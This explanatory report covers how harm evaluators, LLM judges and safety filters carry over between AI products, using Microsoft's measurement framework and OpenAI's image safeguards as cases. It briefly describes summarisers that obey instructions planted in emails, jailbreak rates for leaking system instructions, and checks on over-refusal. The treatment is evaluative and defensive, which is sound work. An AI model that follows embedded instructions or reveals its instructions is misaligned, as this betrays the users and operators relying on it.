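# How safety practices carry over between generative AI products, and what that means for automated harm evaluators

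## What an automated harm evaluator is and what one product can pass to another

A harm evaluator is an automated system that scores the outputs of a generative AI product for a defined harm, such as hateful language or encouragement of self-harm. Some evaluators are LLM judges, which are general language models that follow written instructions. Others are guard models, which developers train to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Companies rely on both because their products generate far more text than human reviewers could label. Many of these companies have more than one product, so with each new release they have to decide how much of their earlier testing still applies.

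Suppose a company has a chatbot in public use. The company has a list of harms, rules about what the chatbot may produce, several thousand test conversations, and a classifier that agrees well with human reviewers. Next month it will release an email summariser that runs on the same model. Which of its safety tests can the company keep?

The list of harms still looks about right, since users don't want slurs in a summary either, but whether violent content counts as a failure depends on the product. A chatbot should never threaten its user, whereas a summariser should report a threat if a former colleague has emailed the reader one. A summary that leaves the threat out and says only "Tom wrote about Friday's meeting" is a serious failure, even though it would pass any test for violent content.

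Real summarisers have failed in similar ways. In January 2025 Apple switched off its notification summaries for news and entertainment apps. The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* reports that the BBC had complained about a false headline, produced by the feature, that a murder suspect had killed himself. Apple told Silicon Republic (2025) that the suspension was temporary while it worked on improvements. A self-harm evaluator would probably have let that headline through. The severity scale in Microsoft's *Risk and safety evaluators*, the documentation for a hosted evaluation service, puts self-harm terms in an informational context in its lowest band. Microsoft's Copilot assistant failed differently in early 2026, when it summarised emails that users had labelled confidential. In a statement to ITPro for *Microsoft Copilot bug saw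 AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. The summaries may have been inoffensive, and an evaluator that checks only the text for harmful content cannot detect that kind of failure.

### From a definition to a defect rate

*A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms in Generative AI* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline that Microsoft built for chatbots, summarisers and similar products. Its steps serve as the model here.

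To build an automated harm evaluator, domain experts first define what counts as the harm and how severe its various forms are. They then write templates for test inputs, with blanks for names, topics or groups of people. In one template, a user called John asks a search chatbot about a topic, which the program fills in from a list. A second language model takes each completed template as its instructions and writes the user's side of the conversation, while the product under test supplies the other side. The pipeline treats the product as a black box that accepts inputs and returns outputs, so the same pipeline can test a different product.

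Labelling comes next. An LLM judge (GPT-4, in 2023) receives each conversation together with annotation guidelines, the written instructions for labelling. These contain the harm definition, some worked examples and a "defect definition", which draws the line between what this particular product may produce and what it may not. Magooda and colleagues compare the judge's labels with human labels while they develop the guidelines for each harm. After that the pipeline runs without human labellers, and the last step is to count:

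defect rate = (outputs that meet the defect definition) / (all outputs tested)

The defect definition is often a threshold on a severity scale. Microsoft's service scores content from 0 to 7 and, unless the developer changes the setting, passes anything at 3 or below. Say the company runs 200 summaries through a violence evaluator on that scale and gets these scores:

| Severity score | 0–1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
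|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of summaries | 150 | 20 | 14 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Sixteen summaries score above 3, so the defect rate is 8%. If the company moves the threshold to 5, the rate falls to 2%, even though the summariser hasn't changed. Counting scores of 3 or above, rather than only those above 3, gives 15%. The two rules are easy to confuse. Magooda and colleagues count scores of 7 or more in their worked example but only scores above the threshold in their formula.

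They also caution that a defect rate of 0% means only that the product failed none of the tests in that set. It is not an absolute measure of how often the harm occurs in the world. Two systems can be compared only when they face identical tests, so if the chatbot scores 2% on its conversations and the summariser scores 2% on a set of emails, the company can't conclude that the two are equally safe.

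### Finding failures, counting them, reducing them

The defect rate belongs to measurement, one of three jobs that people tend to lump together as safety testing. In the Microsoft Research podcast *AI Frontiers with Hanna Wallach*, Wallach, a research manager at the company, lists the stages of Microsoft's internal standard as identify, measure and mitigate. The standard way to identify individual failures is red teaming, in which people or programs probe a product for ways to make it fail. Measurement establishes how common and how severe the failures are, and mitigation reduces them. Wallach criticizes teams that go straight from a striking red-team case to a fix, because without measurement they know neither the extent of the problem nor whether the fix worked.

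*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024) reports that the model behind Apple's email and message summaries tended to follow instructions, or answer questions, in the text it was supposed to summarise. A red teamer can show that this failure exists with one email, but measuring how often it happens requires a set of emails that resembles what users receive. To reduce this failure, Apple's engineers added many examples of such content, paired with proper summaries, to the training data. According to Google's help pages, its Gemini assistant checks emails for malicious instructions before summarising them and leaves out any that it flags. A chatbot that never handles other people's documents doesn't need that safeguard, and its red-team archive will contain little that tests it.

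In its guidance for developers, Google similarly distinguishes red teaming, which it calls less structured, from "assurance evaluations", which use standardised and closely managed datasets. Red teaming findings then inform mitigation and help improve evaluations.

Filtering is among the oldest mitigations. A classifier inspects each prompt or response and blocks the ones it flags. Companies can also use a classifier that flags harmful responses to compute a defect rate, and some do use one classifier for both. Microsoft's evaluator for copyrighted text runs on its Azure AI Content Safety service, whose purpose includes stopping such text from reaching users. If a product blocks everything its filter flags, and the company then measures the remaining outputs with the same classifier at the same threshold, the measured defect rate will be zero, because the classifier will again miss whatever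 it missed the first time.

### Counting the evaluator's errors

The two uses also tolerate different errors. Suppose human reviewers and the evaluator each label the same 1,000 responses from the chatbot, and assume for now that the human labels are always correct.

| | Humans: harmful | Humans: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator: harmful | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Evaluator: harmless | 20 | 855 | 875 |
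| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that the evaluator wrongly labels harmful (45 of 900, or 5%). The false negative rate is the share of harmful outputs that it wrongly labels harmless (20 of 100, or 20%). Precision is the share of its "harmful" labels that are correct (80 of 125, or 64%). Human–model agreement is the share of all outputs for which the human and evaluator labels match (935 of 1,000, or 93.5%).

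Used as a filter, this classifier would block 45 harmless outputs and let 20 harmful ones through, and each of those 65 errors would affect someone. It works better for measuring the defect rate. The true rate is 10% and the measured rate is 12.5%, because the 20 harmful outputs it missed partly offset the 45 harmless ones it flagged. If it had flagged only 20 harmless outputs, the measured rate would have been exactly right even though 40 labels were wrong.

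*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a similar case. Researchers asked six language models to find defects, such as false facts and broken logic, in documents with planted errors. Three of the models produced an overall defect rate inside the human annotators' 95% confidence interval (62.7% to 72.9%), but they flagged different documents from the ones the humans flagged. Those models could have been used to estimate the overall rate, but not to decide which documents to remove. The researchers kept the human labels throughout. Planted errors are not harms in the sense of this report, but a harm evaluator can match the human rate in the same way while flagging different items.

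Errors that cancel offer little reassurance, because the cancellation depends on how common the harm is, which tends to change between products. Suppose the evaluator moves to the email summariser and, optimistically, its two error rates stay the same. Only 1% of summaries are harmful, compared with 10% of chat responses.

| | Chatbot | Email summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs tested | 1,000 | 2,000 |
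| Harmful, by human labels | 100 | 20 |
| Harmful outputs flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 45 | 99 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 64% | 14% |
| Human–model agreement | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| True defect rate | 10% | 1% |
| Measured defect rate | 12.5% | 5.75% |

The measured rate is now almost six times the true one, and six of every seven flags are false alarms, even though agreement with humans has gone up. A company that carried over only the agreement figure would conclude that its evaluator had improved. An analyst who knows the two error rates can correct the measured rate, provided that those rates still hold for the new product.

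Errors that all run in one direction don't cancel out at any level of harm, though they can be acceptable for one of the two uses. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), two reviewers checked 200 of an LLM judge's evaluations and found that it flagged harm more often than they did. Whenever the judge flagged no harm, the reviewers' consensus was also that there was none. A judge like that would work well for screening, since people could safely skip whatever it cleared, but it would inflate a defect rate. The judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) erred in the opposite direction, missing subtle harms that two safety experts caught, so the researchers treat their measured attack success rates as lower bounds.

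That second case also shows why the denominators of error rates need checking. The researchers report a "false positive rate" of 3.7% and a "false negative rate" of 9.6%, but they calculate both as shares of all 270 responses, with 10 false positives and 26 missed harms. Combined with the reported precision of 94.4%, these counts imply roughly 195 harmful responses and 75 harmless ones, so both rates come to about 13% on the definitions above. The paper's description of the judge as "rarely too strict" looks much weaker with a false positive rate of 13% than with one of 3.7%.

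### Agreement with whom?

Raw agreement flatters an evaluator when harm is rare. One that called all 2,000 summaries harmless would agree with the humans 99% of the time. For this reason researchers usually report Cohen's kappa as well, which discounts the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

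A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For the chatbot, chance agreement is 80%, so kappa is (0.935 − 0.80) / 0.20, or about 0.68. For the summariser, kappa drops to 0.22, a decline that raw agreement doesn't show.

A kappa of 0.68 is hard to interpret without knowing how much people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators labelled 90 model responses for violations of a rubric, with two people on each response. The LLM judge agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the annotators agreed with one another 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). On that rubric, the judge agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other. The models in *Anti-AI in the Wild* look much worse by the same comparison, since the best of them reached 0.57 and the human annotators reached 0.92.

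Looser measures of agreement deserve more suspicion. Magooda and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 266 examples, scoring from 1 to 5 how well an answer stuck to its source. GPT-4 matched the human score exactly in 60% of cases, came within one point in 80.5% and came within two points in 93.6%. The last figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because a judge that gave every answer a 3 would always be within two points. Magooda and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and say they still need to know how well humans agree with each other on the task.

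Human labels can be wrong too. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), two annotators independently reviewed 80 rounds of transcripts from an AI agent that handled transactions for real users. One marked 15 defects and the other 9. In seven of their eight disagreements, one had caught a genuine defect that the other missed. An evaluator that found all of those defects would have appeared to raise false alarms when compared with either annotator alone.

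### What can be passed on

The company's question breaks into several smaller ones because a "safety test" has separate parts, each of which can be reused in a new product without the others. The table lists them from most general to most specific.

| What the chatbot team can pass on | What would show that it works for the summariser |
|---|---|
| Working process (who defines, tests, labels and signs off) | Teams that follow it find the serious harms before release, and few new kinds surface afterwards |
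| Harm taxonomy (the list of harm categories with definitions) | Reviewers can place nearly all of the summariser's real failures in its categories, and agree on where |
| Content policy (what the product may and may not produce) | Its verdicts on real summaries are the ones the product's owners would defend, without a growing list of exceptions |
| Test inputs | Recast as emails, they still provoke failures, and they cover the kinds of failure that users meet |
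| Annotation guidelines | People who label summaries with them agree about as well as they did on chat responses |
| Trained classifier | Its false positive and false negative rates on human-labelled summaries are close to those on chat |
| Score threshold | The same cut-off still separates acceptable from unacceptable outputs |
| Validation result (how well the evaluator matched human labels) | A fresh human-labelled sample of summaries gives similar error rates |

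The right-hand column is stricter than what companies usually report, and the rest of this report relies on the distinction between reuse and transfer. *Reuse* means that a team adopted something from an earlier product, while *transfer* means that somebody showed it to work on the new one. Microsoft states in its documentation that its evaluators draw on insights from two earlier products, GitHub Copilot and Bing. This claim of reuse may well be true, but it gives a customer no way to judge how the evaluators perform on an email summariser.

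Apple's summariser is the closest real counterpart to the example. Apple reused its company-wide safety taxonomy, which is near the top of the table, and built much of the rest. Human graders scored each summary for harmfulness according to that taxonomy, and for readability, completeness, faithfulness to the source, and style and format. Apple's engineers write that the product specifications called for tailor-made guidelines, metrics and graders, and they built new datasets to simulate the contents of users' inboxes and notifications. Apple was still working this way a year later. The taxonomy in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) had 6 categories and 58 subcategories, and Apple assessed each feature before release with datasets designed for that feature's risks, as well as testing the underlying models. All of this is Apple's own account. It shows that the taxonomy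 was usable for summaries, which is some evidence of transfer, but the BBC's headline gives reason to doubt that the 58 subcategories caught what went wrong with summaries.

Test inputs carry over only in part. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* advises developers to make their tests represent the product's own policies, failure modes, intended uses and edge cases. By that standard, a chatbot's test conversations are a poor fit for a summariser even where the harm is identical, because people don't converse with a summariser. The company could keep the topics but rewrite the conversations as texts to summarise.

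The lower rows are easier to test than the upper ones, and they seem more likely to fail. In a transparency note on its evaluation service, Microsoft says the service can simulate adversarial inputs for summarisation, but lists only question answering and multi-turn chat as supported scenarios for automated labelling. A customer could therefore use the service to attack an email summariser, but scoring the results would fall outside the supported uses. Microsoft also advises customers to consider a different threshold if their domain treats some content as more sensitive. To validate the text evaluators, people and the automated annotator both labelled 500 single-turn English texts for each kind of harm. Their labels matched often for sexual and self-harm content but less often for violence and hate, partly because the human and automated guidelines had diverged. Microsoft warns that the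 findings might not generalise to other languages and that it needs more experiments to know about longer conversations. The validation therefore leaves open how well the evaluators work on multi-turn chat, which is a supported use, and is even weaker evidence for how they would work on a summary of forty emails.

People who work on these systems disagree about how much a company can reuse from one product to the next. Some think products should share a single measurement framework, with common processes and harm definitions, and each team should fill in the details for its own product. Others think harm depends so heavily on how people use a product that each one needs its own evaluator, and that adapting an old one may save no work. A third group thinks a single evaluator can serve many products if it takes each product's written policy as an input, so a new release requires a new policy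 document but no change to the classifier. Microsoft's preview evaluator for "prohibited actions" by AI agents is a small working example of this approach. It checks an agent's behaviour against a list of forbidden actions that the user has verified.

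## The case for a shared measurement framework: from Bing Chat to Microsoft's other products

Microsoft is the best-documented example of the first view, that products should share one measurement framework. A small research team there devised a way to measure unfairness in AI systems, extended it to test Bing Chat, and helped publish a general version in 2023. By 2025 the company described a very similar pipeline as its own way of measuring AI risks and offered evaluators to its cloud customers. Nearly all of this history comes from Microsoft itself.

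### From fairness harms to Bing Chat

Hanna Wallach, who managed the team, said on Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* podcast in 2023 that she first heard about GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. Colleagues who tried an early version found that it still had GPT-3's risks, some of them possibly amplified, and that its more persuasive writing brought new ones. A couple of months later she learned that Microsoft was building the model into its Bing search engine, and the company asked her to lead the research on harmful content.

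Her applied scientists had already spent eight months on a framework for measuring fairness-related harms, such as stereotyping and demeaning language, and had developed it through work with several Microsoft products. Bing Chat was a harder case because it could write about any subject, its conversations ran over many turns, and the company was worried about other harmful content as well as unfairness. The team extended the framework to cover all three.

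The framework starts from a harm taxonomy grounded in the social sciences and linguistics, which divides broad ideas like "demeaning" into narrower ones like "stigmatising". The team uses the taxonomy to write templates for user questions. In one of Wallach's examples, the user wants to persuade their sister of a claim about dating a certain kind of person. A program uses word lists to fill in a description of the sister, the kind of person and the claim. Some combinations test for prejudice about ethnicity and others for prejudice about sexuality. Changing only the claim can turn a test for stigmatising into one for stereotyping. With 20 groups and 30 claims, this template would produce 600 questions, and the team would know which harm and group each one targets.

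Very little in that template depends on Bing. A team could test an email summariser by putting the same claim into an email and checking whether the summary endorses it.

The same taxonomy shaped the annotation guidelines that human experts used to label Bing Chat's answers. Because early testers had noticed that GPT-4 showed some promise at identifying harmful content, the team rewrote those guidelines as instructions for GPT-4. Wallach told Microsoft Research that it took repeated revision to get the model's labels to agree acceptably well with the experts', but she didn't give an agreement figure or say what level the team considered acceptable.

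If the tests and the labels come from one taxonomy, they are consistent, but they also have the same gaps. When the taxonomy leaves out a harm, the templates won't be designed to provoke it and GPT-4 will have no guideline for detecting it, so the defect rate will stay low however often the harm occurs.

The Bing Chat team therefore inherited a working process, a taxonomy and a way of writing tests, but it wrote new instructions for GPT-4 and checked them against experts. A shared framework is easiest to defend when teams reuse the general parts and redo the specific ones, as this team did. The argument doesn't cover every kind of reuse, since Wallach also said that adapting outside benchmarks to Microsoft's products was often no easier than starting from scratch. The framework took eight months to build, but she didn't say how long it took to extend it to Bing Chat, so nobody outside Microsoft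 can calculate how much time the framework saved.

### The general version

Magooda and colleagues, including Wallach, published a general version of the framework in October 2023. The pipeline described in the previous section stays the same from one test to the next, but experts write separate templates, definitions and guidelines for each harm. The paper calls these measurement resources.

Separating the pipeline from the resources reduces the work needed to cover many products. A company that wants to measure 10 harms in each of 20 products would need 200 evaluators if it built each one separately. With a shared framework, it would need 10 sets of resources, 20 connections to products, and a defect definition for each pair of product and harm, though many of these definitions would be identical. Most of the expert labour goes into the 10 sets of resources. The framework saves less work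 if each of the 200 pairs also needs its own check against human labels. Magooda and colleagues check agreement with human labels for each harm but not for each product. This takes much less work than checking every pair, but it relies on the assumption that an evaluator validated on one product will be about as accurate on the others.

The worked example is groundedness, or how well an answer sticks to its source material. The experts prepared questions and files containing the relevant information. The simulated user asked the questions, and the model under test had instructions to answer only from the files. GPT-4 read the question, the answer and the source, and scored the answer from 1 to 5. As mentioned earlier, its score exactly matched the human score for 60% of 266 answers.

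The wording of the guidelines may explain some of the disagreement. Under them, GPT-4 should give a 5 if the answer follows from the source, a 1 if the source shows it to be false, and a score in between if the source does neither. Suppose an employee asks about the company's travel policy, and the chatbot answers correctly but adds that the policy took effect in March. If the source doesn't mention a date, the guidelines point to a middle score. Yet the paper also describes a 1 as the score for an answer that is "not grounded", which fits the invented date too. Two labellers could therefore agree on what is wrong with the answer, but one could give it a 3 and the other a 1.

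In a shared framework, a flaw like that affects every product that uses the guidelines, and so does any improvement. Somebody is also more likely to notice the flaw when many people use the same guidelines than if 20 teams had each written their own.

### Comparing three models

The framework's main demonstration is a comparison of three language models, which the paper doesn't name. GPT-4 played the user and also labelled the conversations. These are the defect rates:

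| Test | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.37% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Violent content | 17.7% | 17.5% | 17.1% |
| Hateful or unfair content | 14.9% | 14.4% | 13.2% |
| Reproducing songs | 45.8% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Reproducing books | 2.75% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Reproducing news | 9.6% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Jailbreak: adult content | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Jailbreak: illegal persuasion | 4.1% | 4% | 4% |
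| Jailbreak: leaking its instructions | 79.4% | 51.5% | 53% |

Magooda and colleagues conclude that Models 2 and 3 may suit real products better than Model 1 because they reproduced less copyrighted material and were less likely to reveal their instructions. The large gaps for songs and leaked instructions support this, but Model 1 reproduced material from books at half the rate of the others.

The small gaps mean much less. The paper gives no sample sizes with these rates, but if each model had been tested on 1,000 separate conversations about hateful content, two equally safe models would differ by chance by 1.7 points or more, the gap between Models 1 and 3, over a quarter of the time. Models 2 and 3 have the same rates for songs, books and news, which Magooda and colleagues take as a hint that their tests may need expanding to tell the two models apart.

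This comparison is good evidence that a team can run one set of tests on several models, and it shows the kind of result a company could act on. It is weaker evidence about other products. All the tests simulated conversations, so only the model changed between them. Magooda and colleagues designed the framework for summarisation too, but they report no summarisation results. The table's nine rows also leave out groundedness, the only harm for which the paper reports agreement with human labels.

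Besides warning that a defect rate of 0% doesn't prove safety, Magooda and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The simulated user may not behave like real people, and if it doesn't write the way some demographic groups do, the tests will underestimate harm to those groups. A model that tends to produce a certain kind of harmful content may also be bad at recognising it. They also saw GPT-4 justify a score by citing things that weren't in the conversation.

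GPT-4 also sometimes labelled the same conversation differently on different runs, so the researchers ran it several times, for example five or seven, and took the majority label. Majority voting works well for random errors. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. Voting doesn't help when a judge misapplies the definition, because it will make the same mistake on every run.

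The measured amount of harmful content is not necessarily a lower bound on the real amount, although they advise treating it as one because missing a harm probably has worse consequences than raising a false alarm. That is a reason for caution, but an evaluator with many false positives can report far more harm than there is. For the email summariser in the previous section, the measured rate was almost six times the true one.

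The most important limitation of a shared framework is its reliance on resources that experts supply. Magooda and colleagues warn that if these resources are bad, the pipeline gives no immediate sign of it. A muddled harm definition produces a percentage that looks as precise as one based on a good definition. If teams share the muddled definition, every product gets a misleading defect rate instead of just one, and the results will look reassuringly consistent.

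### From internal tool to customer service

Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes the company's measurement pipelines in terms close to the 2023 paper's. Microsoft says it compares the evaluator's labels with human ones and improves them "as needed". It doesn't trace the pipelines back to Bing Chat in that passage, so the connection is partly an inference from the shared design and the people involved.

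During 2024 Microsoft extended the pipelines to new harms and new kinds of output. It added tests for harmful images, for wrong answers to voters' questions about elections, and for the reproduction of song lyrics, news, recipes and publicly licensed code. To cover audio, engineers added a transcription step and ran the resulting text through the existing pipeline, which let them reuse most of the system unchanged.

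Repeating the same tests also makes it easier to compare releases of a model. The team behind Microsoft's Phi family of small language models often used similar text and image evaluations from one release to the next, and found that Phi-4 resisted jailbreaks better than earlier releases and refused harmful prompts more often. If the team had designed new tests for each release, it would have been hard to tell whether the model had improved or the tests had become easier. More refusals are an improvement only if the model doesn't also refuse harmless requests. For Phi-3, the team checked this with the public XSTest dataset.

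Microsoft offers customers many of the tools it uses internally. By 2025 its Azure AI Foundry platform, where companies build AI applications, had evaluators for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content in text and images, and for copyrighted material, prompt attacks and ungrounded answers. Nearly all of these correspond to something that Magooda and colleagues had tested or discussed in 2023. Other evaluators checked whether an AI agent kept to its task and called the right tools. Customers could also build their own, and Microsoft suggests off-topic conversations, friendliness and mentions of competitors as examples. A bank might use one to check whether its chatbot recommends a rival's mortgage, which no general harm taxonomy would include.

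Some of these customers are inside Microsoft. The marketing department runs a web agent called Ask Microsoft, which answers questions about products, prices and licences. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the teams behind it use Foundry's tools to check its groundedness and safety, and they halt deployment if the agent falls short of the required quality. This is how a shared framework should work, because a marketing department gets a usable safety test without having to employ measurement specialists. However, Microsoft doesn't give the agent's scores or say how well the evaluators matched human judgement on questions about licensing.

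Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the blog post that launched its latest transparency report, argues that nobody can meaningfully assess progress if every organisation measures AI risks differently. Microsoft is working with MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, on common tests for areas such as resistance to jailbreaks and performance in different languages. The same argument for common measurement applies equally to departments within one company.

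### Ten reviews every working day

Scale is probably the best practical argument for a shared framework. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, up from more than 1,300 cases in 2024. That is about ten every working day. If each had needed its own eight-month development effort, as the original fairness framework did, the year's releases would have taken more than 1,600 team-years. No company would do that, so without shared testing, products would often get very little testing.

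The figure of 2,500 counts reviews, and a shared evaluator did not necessarily score every one of those products. Employees answer a short set of factual questions about what they are releasing, and an internal system then directs them to the requirements that apply. Product teams do some of the assessment themselves, following common guidance. Central teams also test high-impact technologies, which include more capable general-purpose models and generative AI. This testing consists of adversarial testing by the company's AI Red Team and what Microsoft calls systematic measurement, which developed from the kind of work Wallach described.

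Microsoft says that its central testing platform covered more capabilities, risks and quality metrics than in the year before. It added public benchmarks on subjects such as biology research, AI companionship and the fair representation of people. It also built a tool that helps write new evaluations. The tool takes the definition of a risk, breaks it into parts, generates test queries, labels the answers and calculates the metrics, with policy and domain experts "in the loop". In 2023, experts wrote the annotation guidelines by hand. Automating some of that work should make new evaluators much cheaper to build, but it also affects the part of the process where, as Magooda and colleagues warned, mistakes are hardest to notice. The reliability of new evaluators therefore depends heavily on how closely the experts examine what the tool produces.

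Microsoft's Sociotechnical Alignment Center, a group within Microsoft Research, found what the 2026 report calls "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in evaluations by LLM judges, and showed that common approaches can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. The group proposes a more rigorous shared method that splits measurement into a detailed description of the risk, the test data, the labelling and the final metrics, and it calls for validation of each part. By this reasoning, Microsoft should respond to a bad evaluator by improving the shared framework, because replacing it with 2,500 separate frameworks would only make errors harder to find. That seems right, though a sound method doesn't guarantee that every evaluator built with it is accurate.

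Some products in the reports needed more than the common tests, most clearly Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using people's health records and data from wearable devices. Its developers worried that it might rely on poor sources or answer before it had enough information. If a user mentions a sore calf but not the long flight they have just taken, even a factually correct reply could be unsafe. An evaluator for violent or sexual content would not flag that reply. The team designed automated tests with clinical and safety experts, and more than 250 licensed clinicians took part in human evaluations. For Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings for its user, the developers also ran custom evaluations of how well it resisted attacks and kept to its task. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" but gives no figures and does not say what it was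 higher than.

These cases are compatible with a shared framework if it consists of a common core with additions. The latest version of Microsoft's internal rules, the Responsible AI Standard, is organised this way, with core requirements for each layer of technology (models, platforms and applications) and further requirements for particular scenarios, such as agents or emotionally sensitive conversations.

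The company's image generators show how the two fit together, and provide some evidence that the reused part still worked. For MAI-Image-1, released in autumn 2025, Microsoft tested the model without filters, added them, and then strengthened them where images got through. It made the filters more sensitive to images of children, accepting some false positives as a result. MAI-Image-2 followed in spring 2026 with the same baseline safety stack. To check that the stack still worked, people reviewed more than 2,000 of the new model's images. They found only a very small number that were potentially harmful, all of them ambiguous, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. By the previous section's distinction, this is transfer as well as reuse, because somebody checked the new product.

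Still, the check was limited. Microsoft reports neither the number of potentially harmful images nor a false positive rate for either model. A threshold that blocked the right images from the first model might block too many or too few from the second, and reviewing the images that got through doesn't reveal which harmless requests the filters refused. The image team also built its own product-specific safety evaluation platform after the first release to complement central testing, even though it had Microsoft's shared tools.

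A shared framework is still useful after release. When Microsoft confirms a problem in one AI service, it opens what it calls companion cases for other services that use similar models, to check whether they have it too. In its 2025 report, Microsoft adds that attackers often exploit differences between the safety systems of different products. Attackers will tend to find a product that is easier to misuse than the others, and common tests make it more likely that the company finds it first.

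Reports from outside Microsoft could also reveal which harms the evaluators missed. In 2025 Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions, and over 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classifies 13% of cases as "AI-derived harm", which would be about 80. For each of those, the company could check whether its evaluators had tested the product for that harm before release and passed it. Microsoft does not publish this comparison, but even a rough one would help show whether the common tests work better for some products than for others.

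The Microsoft sources provide plenty of evidence that teams reuse the framework, and good reason to think that reuse saves money. But none of them compares an evaluator's accuracy on one product with its accuracy on another.

The comparison matters because of how evaluator errors affect defect rates:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

If the evaluator makes errors at the same rates on two products, the false positives largely cancel when a company subtracts one measured rate from the other:

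difference in measured rates = (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate) × difference in true rates

The chatbot and email summariser from the previous section had true defect rates of 10% and 1%, a difference of 9 points. With a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 5%, the evaluator shrinks the difference to 0.75 × 9, or 6.75 points. It greatly overstates the summariser's rate but still ranks the two products correctly. A flawed evaluator can be good enough for ranking products, which is an advantage of using the same one everywhere.

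Now suppose that the false positive rate on summaries is 13% instead of 5%, perhaps because the evaluator flags every summary that mentions a threat in the original email. The summariser's measured rate rises to 13.7%, above the chatbot's 12.5%, even though harm is ten times as common in the chatbot. A company that trusted this ranking would prioritise fixing the wrong product. To rule this out, Microsoft would have to publish both error rates for a few quite different products, using human-labelled samples from each. It may well have much of the data, since it already compares its evaluators with human annotations.

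## The case for inheriting safeguards: OpenAI's image and video products

Microsoft's teams share a way of measuring harm, but OpenAI's image and video teams have gone further by passing safeguards from one product to the next. Each product started with much of its predecessor's safety stack, meaning the filters, classifiers, refusals and monitoring that surround a model. Its developers then added protections to cover the risks of its new capabilities.

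Reusing safeguards makes sense because most harmful requests aren't new. People who asked an image generator for nude pictures of a celebrity will ask a video generator for the same thing, and the old blocklist is ready on launch day. Developers can spend their time on the new risks. But an old safeguard may work less well on a new kind of content without anyone noticing, because it still blocks some of it.

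| Product | Taken over | Added | What made the additions necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 (2022) | Method for filtering training images, from an earlier model called GLIDE | Filters on prompts and uploads, limits on realistic faces | Public access to an image generator |
| DALL·E 3 (2023) | Training-data filters, blocklists, Moderation API | ChatGPT refusals, prompt rewriting, new classifiers for finished images | Image requests inside a chatbot, harmless wording that produces harmful pictures |
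| Sora (December 2024) | Moderation API, DALL·E image classifier, blocklists, prompt rewriting | Frame scanning, under-18 classifier, language-model filters | Motion, uploaded photos and videos, public feeds |
| GPT-4o image generation (March 2025) | Chatbot refusals, Sora's under-18 classifier | Monitor that reasons about policies, limits on editing photos of children | Editing of uploaded images, greater realism |
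| Sora 2 (September 2025) | Safeguards from all the products above except DALL·E 2, which OpenAI doesn't name separately | Checks on speech and comments, consent for likenesses, stricter feed filters | Sound, videos of real users, a social app |

### A text classifier trained on real traffic

OpenAI's Moderation API checks text for harmful content. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the classifier behind it. The researchers defined five main categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and three severe subcategories, and trained a small GPT model to score text for each of the eight.

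The main difficulty was distribution shift, a difference between the text a classifier learns from and the text it later scores. Public datasets of abusive language consisted mostly of short texts, often from Twitter or Wikipedia. The text OpenAI's customers sent was usually much longer and contained worked examples for the model to imitate. A classifier trained on the public data learned some incidental patterns. For example, it gave high hate scores to text containing a "#", probably because so many of the hateful examples were tweets.

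Harm was also rare in real traffic. Only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm, so labelling random prompts would have turned up few examples. The team instead used active learning, in which the current classifier helps to choose what people label next. The team selected about 2,000 of 500,000 real samples, some at random, some for their high harm scores and some because the classifier was least certain about them. About 40% of the selected samples were harmful in some way, compared with 3.4% of a random selection. The team added the new labels to the training data, retrained the classifier and repeated the process.

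Markov and colleagues also tested how much the real samples helped. The scores below summarise precision across all possible thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the share of texts that are harmful.

| Training data | Hate | Violence | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.490 | 0.063 |
| The same plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.532 | 0.086 |
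| The same plus 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic | 0.843 | 0.640 | 0.621 |

The researchers also tried to close the gap without new labels. They trained the model so that a second network could not easily distinguish public text from real traffic using the model's internal representations. With only public labels, this raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. With labelled traffic available, it raised the score only from 0.621 to 0.632. These results come from a small model in 2022, and current models probably handle unfamiliar text better, but labelled examples from the product improved self-harm detection more than anything else the team tried.

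Products that reused the classifier inherited its limits. Only about 5% of its training examples were not in English, and the team had not rigorously tested it on other languages. Markov and colleagues also note that "I will kill you" may be acceptable in fiction, but the classifier would label it as violent, which matters more for a product that people use to make films.

### From prompts to pictures

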